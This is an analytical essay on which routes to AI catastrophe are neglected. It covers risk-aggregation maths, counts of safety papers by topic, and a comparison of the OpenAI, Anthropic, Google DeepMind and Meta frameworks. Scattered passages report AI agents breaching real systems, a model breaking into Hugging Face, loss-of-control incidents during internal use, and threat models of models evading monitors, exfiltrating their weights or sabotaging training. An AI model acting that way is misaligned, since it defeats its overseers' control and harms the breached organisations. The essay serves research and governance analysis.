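# Neglected risks in frontier AI safety work, 2024–2026

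## What would it mean for a route to AI catastrophe to be neglected?

Frontier developers are the small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models can do many tasks, such as producing code and answering scientific questions, so they could cause harm in many ways, but the staff, money and computing power for dealing with those harms are limited. The research, testing, safeguards and rules that developers, governments and funders direct at AI risks make up a safety portfolio. Critics say that too much of this portfolio goes to stopping chatbot users from getting help with weapons or hacking, and too little to other routes to catastrophe.

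Two kinds of company document give outsiders a partial view of the portfolio. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds one. Frameworks set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards in place. Twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A system card is the report a developer publishes with a particular model, describing its tests and safeguards. It may include how well the model answered virology questions and how easily testers found a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse.

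### The complaint and its five candidates

Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, says in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that company evaluations and the government AI institutes focus mainly on biological, chemical and cyber risk. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that the first real-world incidents of "bounded" loss of control (the middle of three grades of severity) all originated in internal deployment, the use of models inside the companies that developed them, and involved all the leading AI companies. In its strongest form, the complaint of neglect is that developers concentrate on outsiders who misuse chatbots, while the systems that have escaped control were running inside the companies.

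The same Harvard Gazette article mentions that AI agents from four companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act over many steps with little human direction. Break-ins are a cyber harm, and developers do test for hacking ability. But critics can fairly say that tests built around a malicious user may miss an agent that hacks without being asked.

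Critics point to at least five pathways, or causal routes from an AI system or its use to catastrophic harm:

- A developer may use a model internally, for its own coding and research, with weaker checks than it applies to released products.
- An AI agent may go beyond its instructions and take harmful actions that nobody wanted.
- Many agents may interact in ways that cause harm, although each looked safe when tested alone.
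- Thieves may copy a model's weights, the trained numbers that constitute the model, and run it without the developer's safeguards.
- People may gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover.

### Effort, safeguards and remaining risk

Saying that one of these pathways gets little research describes the effort spent on it, not how strong its safeguards are or how much risk remains with those safeguards in place. A hypothetical company shows how much these three can differ.

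The company owns a model that can design pathogens. It keeps the model on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room that nobody may enter alone. One engineer looks after the arrangement and nobody writes papers about it. The company also runs a public chatbot, and 200 researchers study how to make it refuse dangerous requests, yet outsiders keep finding jailbreaks. Finally, it has an old translation program that nobody studies or guards. Suppose the numbers over ten years are these:

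| Invented pathway | People working on it | Risk without safeguards | Share of that risk the safeguards remove | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen model in a locked room | 1 | 20% | 99% | 0.2% |
| Public chatbot | 200 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
| Old translation program | 0 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

Ranking the three systems by how few researchers study them would put the chatbot last, even though it carries by far the largest remaining risk. It is also the only one that is clearly under-guarded, meaning that its safeguards are too weak for the size of the risk, however much research it gets. The translation program has no safeguards, but it isn't under-guarded because it doesn't need any.

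Misuse of real chatbots somewhat resembles the second row. Casper thinks that a developer who controls all access to a model and uses all the available tools (training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring users) can make it very secure, though not perfectly. But *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly by company and by type of risk, and that testers could jailbreak some of them quickly and cheaply. If a company does not use existing methods, more research on those methods may do little good.

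A risk's presence on a list of concerns shows only that somebody has recognised it. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a separate heading, "research categories", for risks such as a model deceiving its overseers or sabotaging its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes agents among its subjects and says that research still needs to determine shared best practices for managing their risks. Neither document reports how much effort has followed or how well the resulting safeguards work.

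### Adding up the pathways

Remaining risks on different pathways combine into a total. Let p_i be the probability that pathway i leads to catastrophe within some fixed period, say ten years. The chance of escaping that pathway is 1 − p_i. If the pathways are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of these terms, and the probability of at least one catastrophe is whatever is left:

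P = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

Suppose two independent pathways to catastrophe, A and B, have probabilities of 2% and 10%. The chance of escaping both is 0.98 × 0.90 = 0.882, so P, the chance that at least one happens, is 11.8%. (Simple addition would give 12%, because it double-counts the 0.2% chance that both happen.) If safeguards halve the smaller risk, A, to 1%, P falls by 0.9 percentage points to 10.9%. If they halve the larger risk, B, to 5%, P falls by 4.9 points to 6.9%.

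Under P, a second catastrophe adds nothing to the first. That is reasonable for human extinction, but less so for the events in Casper's study, which need only cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damages. A society can suffer several of those and would want to reduce their total expected harm. The two approaches give nearly the same ranking when the probabilities are small and the harms are similar in size, but a very severe pathway would deserve extra weight.

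Nobody knows the real values of p_i. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes real-world exposure to catastrophic risks as limited, with evidence mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. The Breakthrough Journal essay *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise probabilities like these and argues for examining the actual pathways and the assumptions behind the numbers. I think this is a fair warning about the 11.8%, but a comparison can still be correct when its inputs are quite inaccurate.

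If halving either risk takes the same resources, B remains the better target unless the ratio between the two estimates is off by a factor of five or more.

### The marginal test

Halving two different risks rarely costs the same, so a fair comparison looks at one more unit of effort, such as a year of one researcher's work. Let r_i be the amount that the next unit would take off p_i. The total risk then falls by r_i multiplied by the chance of escaping all the other pathways, which equals

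r_i × (1 − P) / (1 − p_i)

Because 1 − P is the same for every pathway, the ranking depends on r_i / (1 − p_i). A pathway is neglected if moving a unit of effort there from its current use would lower P.

Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) derive the inverse of this ratio in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*. They divide the chance of surviving a risk by its "addressability", the amount by which spending improves that chance, and show that money should go first to the risks where the result is lowest. When survival is unlikely, this can favor the smaller improvement. Raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is worth more than raising another from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both risks is 3.6% (9% × 40%) in the first case and only 3.2% (4% × 80%) in the second. The effect is slight for A and B, where a one-point reduction in B is worth about 9% more than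 a one-point reduction in A. At such levels, priority depends almost entirely on r_i, the amount of risk that the next unit of effort removes.

If halving B takes ten units of effort and halving A takes one, work on A removes 0.9 points per unit and work on B removes an average of 0.49. Work on A is then more effective, although B is five times as likely to end in catastrophe. If the effort required were reversed, work on B would be far more effective. This calculation does not use the share of the portfolio that A already receives.

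Past effort matters indirectly, through diminishing returns. *Against neglectedness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes estimating how quickly returns have fallen and using that to calculate what one more unit of effort would add. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for instance, the 101st unit would achieve about a twentieth as much as the first. But returns don't always fall. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each load takes about as much work to haul away as the one before.

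A pathway may have few researchers because competent people looked at it and found it intractable. Another forum post, *is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, argues that low funding predicts high returns only weakly when other funders share one's values, since they will already have picked the best opportunities. This argument fits frontier developers less well because they also have commercial reasons to prefer some topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) consider reputation, regulation and the usefulness of the research for products. They also warn that their counts of published papers cannot identify good funding opportunities without other information, including how promising an approach is, whether it could do harm and who is well placed to pursue it. The counts also leave out company research that is never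 published.

An uneven allocation may be the best one. If the entire budget could cut either risk A by one percentage point or risk B by five, with constant returns, the optimal allocation would give A nothing. Elga and colleagues asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among three disasters, and the participants spread it more evenly than was optimal. Elga and colleagues concede that constant returns are unrealistic in most situations, and diminishing returns would favour more spreading. Still, discomfort with an uneven allocation is weak evidence that anything is wrong with it.

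Moving effort to one risk also takes it away from another, and nuclear engineers measure these two effects separately. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), defines a "risk reduction worth", which helps to find the improvements that would lower risk most, and a "risk achievement worth", which helps to find the features that most need maintenance. In the invented example of the locked room, new research could remove at most the remaining 0.2% risk, while dismissing the engineer and abandoning the room would bring back a risk of 20%. A later NRC letter, *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, cautions that different measures give different insights into what is important. For AI, this means that a low return on further misuse research would not by itself justify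 cutting the safeguards against misuse.

### Correlated pathways and shared safeguards

The formula for P assumes independence, which is doubtful for several of the five candidates. If A could happen only when B also happened, P would be 10%, and halving A's probability would leave P unchanged. If the two could never happen together, P would be 12%, and halving A's probability would lower P by one percentage point.

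Different routes to catastrophe can easily share causes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several threat models, including one in which deception, programming and long-term planning help a model evade human control. Improvement in these abilities could raise the risks from internal deployment, disobedient agents and groups of agents together. The categories also overlap. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) discusses internal models that might try to copy their own weights out of the company. This would fall under internal deployment, agents acting beyond their instructions and loss of weights, so anyone who added up separate estimates for the three could count it three times.

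Safeguards overlap in the same way. A monitoring system that halves both A and B would bring P down to just under 6%, compared with 6.9% for halving B alone. If the accounts list the system as work on B, pathway A will seem to get no effort even though the system has halved its risk.

A shared safeguard can fail on several pathways at once. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. That weakens every safeguard that depends on test results, whichever pathway it was meant for. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods from systems safety engineering to a generic scenario of coding agents inside a frontier developer. They concluded that routine variation in daily operations can gradually erode the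 independence of safeguards. They reconstructed the scenario from public materials, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how often this happens. The loss of independence matters because two checks that each miss one dangerous action in ten will together miss one in a hundred if they are independent, but one in ten if they share the same blind spots.

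## Where does published safety research go?

Critics complain, among other things, that too much safety work goes to jailbreaks and to tests for biological and cyber capabilities, and too little to everything else. Papers are the easiest part of safety work for outsiders to count, and several people have sorted them by topic. They found many papers on jailbreaks and similar attacks, but very few on biological or cyber tests.

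### Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024

Delaney and colleagues collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. To qualify, a paper had to appear on one of the companies' websites or have a first author who worked at one of them. It also had to be about developing systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The researchers found 80 papers and assigned each to the category that fit best, judging mostly by its title and abstract. The first version of their review left out some relevant papers because of a coding error, so the figures here come from the corrected version of September 2024.

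Human feedback was the largest category, with 31 papers (39%). It includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and methods for supervising models on tasks that people can't easily judge. Another 19 papers (24%) were on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations. Robustness had ten papers (13%) and safety evaluations had nine (11%), while five smaller categories shared the remaining 11 papers. No paper was mainly about interaction between AI systems or about "control", which means preventing harm from a model even if it is working against its developer.

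Jailbreaks and dangerous-capability tests did not dominate what these companies published. They fall under robustness and safety evaluations, which together had 19 papers, less than a quarter of the total. Some of the work these categories cover isn't about misuse at all, such as making models behave reliably on strange inputs that nobody meant as an attack, or testing whether a model can copy its weights to another server or pursues goals that its users did not intend. The true amount of robustness work was probably higher than the count suggests. Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies hold back more of this research than of other kinds, because publishing a defence can help the people trying to break it.

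The fraction also depends on whether human feedback counts as safety research. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built on 323 documented events, reports that RLHF papers rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 and attributes the growth to RLHF becoming standard practice instead of a safety topic. Without the 31 feedback papers, robustness and evaluations would account for 39% of the remaining 49. Excluding all 31 would overcorrect, though, because some feedback research deals with supervising models more capable than their overseers.

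The data may also have gaps. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that one of the study's data files missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability papers and mislabelled two others. Delaney and colleagues replied that a language model had produced the file's labels and that they had reviewed them before finalizing the categories. If the corrected version still has the gap, filling it would not change the order of the categories. Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, so at most seven came from Google DeepMind, and doubling those seven would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 30%.

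The count of zero for multi-agent safety is less reliable. Google DeepMind had published Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation and similar tendencies among agents, but the title "Melting Pot 2.0" contained none of the search terms. Other relevant papers were not counted because their first author worked elsewhere. The companies were doing some research on interacting agents, but they seldom presented it as safety work.

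### Conference papers, 2019 to 2026

Machine-learning researchers publish much of their work at three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. These accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which has not happened yet. A language model classified every paper by its title and abstract, labelling 2,328 as safety research and giving each of those one topic. The first row below combines three topics on attacks on models and defences against them.

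| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (298), red-teaming (286) and safeguards (199) | 783 | 33.6% |
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models on work that people can't easily check) | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
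| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Control | 9 | 0.4% |
| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| Five other topics | 68 | 2.9% |

The critics are right that a large share of safety research relates to jailbreaks. A third of the safety papers are about red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), robustness or safeguards. This figure overestimates the share about jailbreaks, because some of these papers cover other topics, and even fewer are about chatbot users who want help with weapons. Interpretability and alignment training together make up 48% of the papers and are hard to assign to any one pathway. For instance, a method for detecting deception inside a model could be useful both for internal deployment and for agents in the outside world.

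Most of these papers come from outside the frontier developers. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of them, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51. Together that is at most about a tenth of the total, since some papers may have authors from more than one of the companies. The table therefore mainly reflects what academics choose to study. A university group can attack a public chatbot cheaply and without anyone's permission, but it can't observe how a company uses an unreleased model. Some of the concentration on jailbreaks may result from what outsiders can access.

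On biological and cyber tests, the critics' description does not fit the papers. The 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations and the three on biorisk make up 2.5% of all safety papers. Their share of recent work is also small. Safety research grew from 0.3% of accepted papers in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, and three-quarters of the safety papers (1,743) date from 2025 or 2026. Even if all 58 belonged to those two years, they would make up only 3.3% of the safety papers from that period. By the same calculation, multi-agent safety accounts for at most 2.6%.

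*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a map of the field's research agendas, shows a similar imbalance within evaluations. It lists six papers on tests for biological and chemical weapons, compared with 57 in which researchers attack current models or deliberately provoke bad behaviour, and 29 on tests for deception, scheming or sandbagging (a model hiding its true abilities). Cyber tests have no separate heading and may be among the 34 papers on general capability evaluations.

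None of this establishes how much biological and cyber testing the developers do. They describe their tests in system cards, which are not conference papers, and a company could spend heavily on testing without publishing any research on it.

The change in topics over time is less clear. In the classification above, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. A separate classification, of papers from three conferences including NeurIPS and ICML, shows almost the opposite trend. Interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while a broad group covering robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. The early percentages are not very reliable because the three conferences accepted only 26 safety papers in 2020, so labelling a few papers differently could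 reverse the ranking. The 2025 figures are based on far more papers and suggest that attack and defence now take a larger share than the 2019–2026 totals imply, though the 60% group is too broad to compare directly with the first row of the table.

### Harms after release

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identifies a quite different gap. It focuses on what AI products do to people after companies release them. The study covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies (the three that Delaney and colleagues studied, plus Meta and Microsoft) or at six American universities. The researchers used keywords and a language model to select 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which the model sorted into eight categories.

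The companies' papers clustered in two categories, alignment and "testing and evaluation", and most of that research concerns models before release. Work on bias came mainly from the universities. Strauss and colleagues also describe research on the safety of agents as "notably absent", despite the recent boom in agent products. Their category combined single agents with groups of agents, so the small number of papers is evidence that research on both is thin.

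They then searched titles and abstracts for words related to high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. These words appeared in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors' institutions, the companies had just six papers on behavioural risks such as persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Neither group had any on addiction to chatbots or the relationships people form with them.

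The 4% is a share of all the companies' papers on generative AI, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Safety and reliability research of every kind makes up about 17% of those papers, so 4% for a handful of specific harms is not as small as it sounds. Keyword searches also miss some papers. The medical search, for example, used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it could have missed a paper that mentioned only patients.

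Most of these harms lie outside the five pathways. Faulty financial advice and copyright violations do real damage, but they are not obvious routes to catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues blame the present distribution of research partly on commercial motives and partly on concern about existential risk (threats to humanity's survival), which they think has drawn companies towards speculative dangers in the model itself. Someone worried about loss of control could accept every number in their study and agree that research is badly distributed, but reject that diagnosis and want to move research in the opposite direction.

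### What paper counts miss

Another sample, taken from the developers' own websites, consists of 59 OpenAI posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 Google DeepMind papers from 2023 onwards. A language model classified each publication by its title as safety, capabilities or something else. By this measure, the share of safety work was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The arguments over this sample apply to most counts of company research.

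Readers soon pointed out that the sample had missed Anthropic's separate alignment site, which carries many of its safety posts. They also noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that frontier developers rarely publish work that improves their best models. Outsiders can't tell what share of the total goes to safety without knowing how much of that work there is. The person who assembled the sample had expected successful results to be published after about six months, but a commenter replied that only non-public data could settle the question.

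I think the commenter has the stronger argument, at least about safety's share of everything a company does. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and they mention reports that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons. A falling count could therefore reflect more secrecy rather than less work. The mix of topics within published safety research is easier to defend as a measurement, but it still covers only what companies are willing to publish.

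Paper counts are also a poor guide to how many people work on a topic and how much funding it gets. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff, mostly in the companies' training teams, work on "iterative alignment", or adjusting models according to their outputs. It lists only 18 publications for that work, against 44 for sparse coding, a single technique in interpretability. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts research attention to interpretability at about 37 times what the roughly $1 million in recorded grants for it would predict. Grants leave out what companies pay their own researchers, so this ratio exaggerates the mismatch, but a topic can still rank very differently by funding than by papers.

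Counts of safety research also depend on what they include. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines the field much more broadly. ETO's *AI safety* counts 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024 with contributions from authors at American organisations, while the three conferences accepted 585 from the whole world in the same years. This twentyfold difference comes partly from coverage, since ETO searched English-language AI articles from many kinds of publication, and partly from how ETO identifies safety research. ETO's *How we define AI safety* describes a classifier trained on labels from simple rules, many of them keywords, each of which had to be right at least 74% of the time on a development sample. With a definition this loose, a topic's share can vary greatly between counts, but no plausible definition would make biorisk, with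 three papers, a dominant topic.

Finally, a count gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one. *I Had Claude Read Every AI Safety Paper Since 2020*, which used a language model to build a database of nearly 4,000 papers, concluded that most were not substantive and that academics write many of them to advance their careers. This is one newcomer's impression, and the database was biased towards papers that cite an initial set of about 350. But if the impression is even partly right, the third of conference papers on attacks and defences may contain much less useful protection than readers would expect from the count. A small field could also be doing better than its count implies, if its few papers are good.

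### Pathways without a category

A classification can reveal that a pathway gets little research only if it has somewhere to put that research. For the five candidates, the nearest categories are these:

| Pathway | Company papers, 2022 to mid-2024 (80 in total) | Conference papers, 2019–2026 (2,328 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | Control: 0 | Control: 9; monitoring: 53 |
| Agents acting beyond their instructions | Power-seeking: 3; honesty: 3 | Scheming and deception: 34 |
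| Interaction among many agents | Multi-agent safety: 0 | Multi-agent safety: 45 |
| Theft of model weights | No category | No category |
| Gradual disempowerment | No category | No category |

The matches in the first two rows are rough. Control and monitoring can protect against models used inside the company or by customers, so a paper on either may not cover internal deployment. Interpretability and scalable oversight could help with disobedient agents but do not appear in that row. The zeros are also dated. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 22 publications on control and 24 on theory and tools for aligning several AI systems, nearly all from the year to November 2025. These show that researchers had taken up both subjects, but they come from the whole field and not just the three companies, so they can't show whether the developers' own research has changed.

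Weight theft has no category because Delaney and colleagues counted methods of making models harder to steal as technical AI governance, which they left out. The shallow review also excludes secure data centres. Much of the work to prevent theft is ordinary security engineering, such as restricting access and hardening hardware, which need not produce a machine-learning paper. A company with good defences also has reason to keep the details from potential thieves.

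Research on gradual disempowerment is hard to find for another reason. It concerns jobs, culture and political power, so an economist or political scientist might publish it in a journal that none of the machine-learning counts cover. If such a paper appeared at one of the three conferences, the classifier might file it under policy and governance (26 papers) or strategy and forecasting (8). The shallow review comes closest to giving the subject its own category, with a heading for work on aligning institutions, economies and cultures. It lists 13 publications there, but the heading also covers research on conflicting drives within a single AI system.

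## Which risks do company safety frameworks, release tests and laws name?

Paper counts reflect what researchers choose to study and publish, while safety frameworks are closer to a list of what a developer has promised to do. A company may still study a risk for which its framework sets no capability threshold, but no test result would trigger a response.

Bengio and colleagues observe that the frameworks cover only some domains of risk. Biological and chemical weapons are the only domain for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all set thresholds. Their other thresholds differ more than the critics' description suggests. For example, Anthropic's policy has a threshold for sabotage by the company's own models but none for hacking.

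### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which means models speeding up AI research. Each category has a High threshold, for models that make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical threshold, for models that open new ones. The framework also lists "research categories" without thresholds, including long-range autonomy, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological threats.

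The original 2023 Preparedness Framework also had thresholds for persuasion. It rated a model Critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, saying that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi agreed that society has to deal with much of the problem but didn't think this excused the company. He also reported a response from o3, an OpenAI model, that called the company's argument coherent but unconvincing, though this is weak evidence.

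A year later, OpenAI listed manipulation again in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The document names four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach.

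OpenAI treats the four risks very differently. It defines three tiers of ability for cyber offence. At the highest, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. The CBRN tiers are just as specific about biological and chemical threats, but they don't describe a nuclear or radiological capability. OpenAI says this is because researchers can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because anyone trying to build a bomb would still need fissile material and specialised equipment.

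OpenAI also has tiers for loss of control, but calls them exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. A model reaches the second tier if it can do an expert's work on long projects and reliably escape detection, even when someone monitors its written reasoning. At the third tier, monitoring can no longer rule out that the model is evading human control. A company would have trouble confirming that a model had reached this tier, because such a model could defeat the company's checks.

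OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which depend on who runs them and how many accounts they have, because a test of single answers would miss both. But without tiers, no test result on manipulation would count as crossing a threshold before release.

These documents may not last long. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*. It had just found that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company had also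 strengthened its monitoring, which required about 20% extra computing, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI does not seem to have published the rewrite by mid-November. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 version. Its *Safety* news page listed nine items from 7 October to 9 November, including new rules for how models should behave, but no new framework. The list doesn't reach back into September, so OpenAI could have released the rewrite quietly that month, though that would be odd for such a prominent document. On 18 November the company described its safeguards again in *Managing frontier AI risk*, this time arranged by stage (research, internal deployment and external deployment).

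### Anthropic's four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February as version 3.0, with these thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use them.
- **Novel chemical and biological weapons.** The model significantly helps stronger groups, such as expert teams with moderate resources, to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did.
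- **High-stakes sabotage.** People rely heavily on the model and give it extensive access, and it has enough autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly make a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- **Automated research.** The model fully automates or dramatically accelerates the work of large, first-rate research teams. For now, Anthropic tests this only for AI research.

Anthropic has since changed some of the wording. Version 3.1 clarified the threshold for AI research in April, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel weapons in May, according to the company's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

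The sabotage threshold depends partly on how people use a model. A company could cross it without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access and relying on it more. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where models could tamper with the training of their successors. This risk is close to what critics say the frameworks leave out, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses it at length. The section on misaligned models (those pursuing goals their developer did not intend) runs from page 17 to at least page 83.

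Anthropic promises less on sabotage than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not carry out such sabotage. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. It plans to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk. The whole policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its industry-wide recommendations in this way. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations unilaterally, because the world might be less safe if a careful developer stopped while others continued.

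Version 3.0 has no separate threshold for hacking, manipulation or nuclear weapons. It seems to have dropped nuclear and radiological weapons, since a 2025 version had a threshold for developing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The lack of a hacking threshold is more surprising, because Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability. Free Press Journal reported that in summer 2026 the company found evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations.

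Anthropic may still have safeguards against a risk that its policy doesn't name. The company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other legal obligations in separate documents.

### The four companies compared

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also has exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning", the reasoning a model would need to work against its overseers. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 covers only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, though it counts large-scale fraud as a cyber risk. Its 2026 successor, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control.

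In the table, "under study" means that the company names the risk but has only exploratory levels for it or none.

| Risk | OpenAI (2025 and 2026) | Anthropic (2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) | Meta (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Under study | None | Threshold | None |
| Cyberattacks | Threshold | None | Threshold | Threshold |
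| Automated AI research | Threshold | Threshold | Threshold | None |
| Sabotage or loss of control | Under study | Threshold | Under study | None (added in 2026) |
| Harmful manipulation | Under study | None | Threshold | None |
| Interaction among many agents | None | None | None | None |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | None | None | None |

The critics' description fits Meta's 2025 framework best. The other three companies give automated AI research the same formal status as biological weapons, and each has at least draft levels for models that act against their developers.

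None of the four companies has a threshold for interaction among many agents or for gradual disempowerment. Anthropic's entry on automated research comes closest to the second, with a phrase about rapid disruption of the global balance of power, but that describes a sudden shift between states or companies, and gradual disempowerment is slow. Weight theft isn't in the table because it isn't an ability of the model. The frameworks address it through the security measures that a threshold requires.

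Two companies can also use the same heading for different levels of danger. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is much higher. A company would meet it, for example, by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI's lower threshold, High, would apply earlier.

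### Thresholds reached in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its model Astra. This finding was partly a precaution, because OpenAI treats some models as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that they have. By 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI said that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

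Those abilities alone would not have crossed any threshold in Anthropic's policy. The two companies may be equally cautious, but because their written policies differ, "no threshold reached" is a poor way to compare their models.

Anthropic took nine months to reach its main finding of the year, which concerned automated research. In February, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, then called AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. In April, it explained that "doubling" meant the pace of improvement in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers. The pace may not double when productivity does, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to finish their experiments.

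The August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then checked this part of the report using non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the figure behind the disagreement, an acceleration of 1.97, which METR calculated from the numbers in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not crossed". Because the estimate is so close to two, the answer depends more on how one measures AI progress than on what the models can do.

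On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing as saying that the decision rested on what the company expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an acceleration that it expects but has not yet observed. This rule makes sense because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, so a company that waited for them would always act late.

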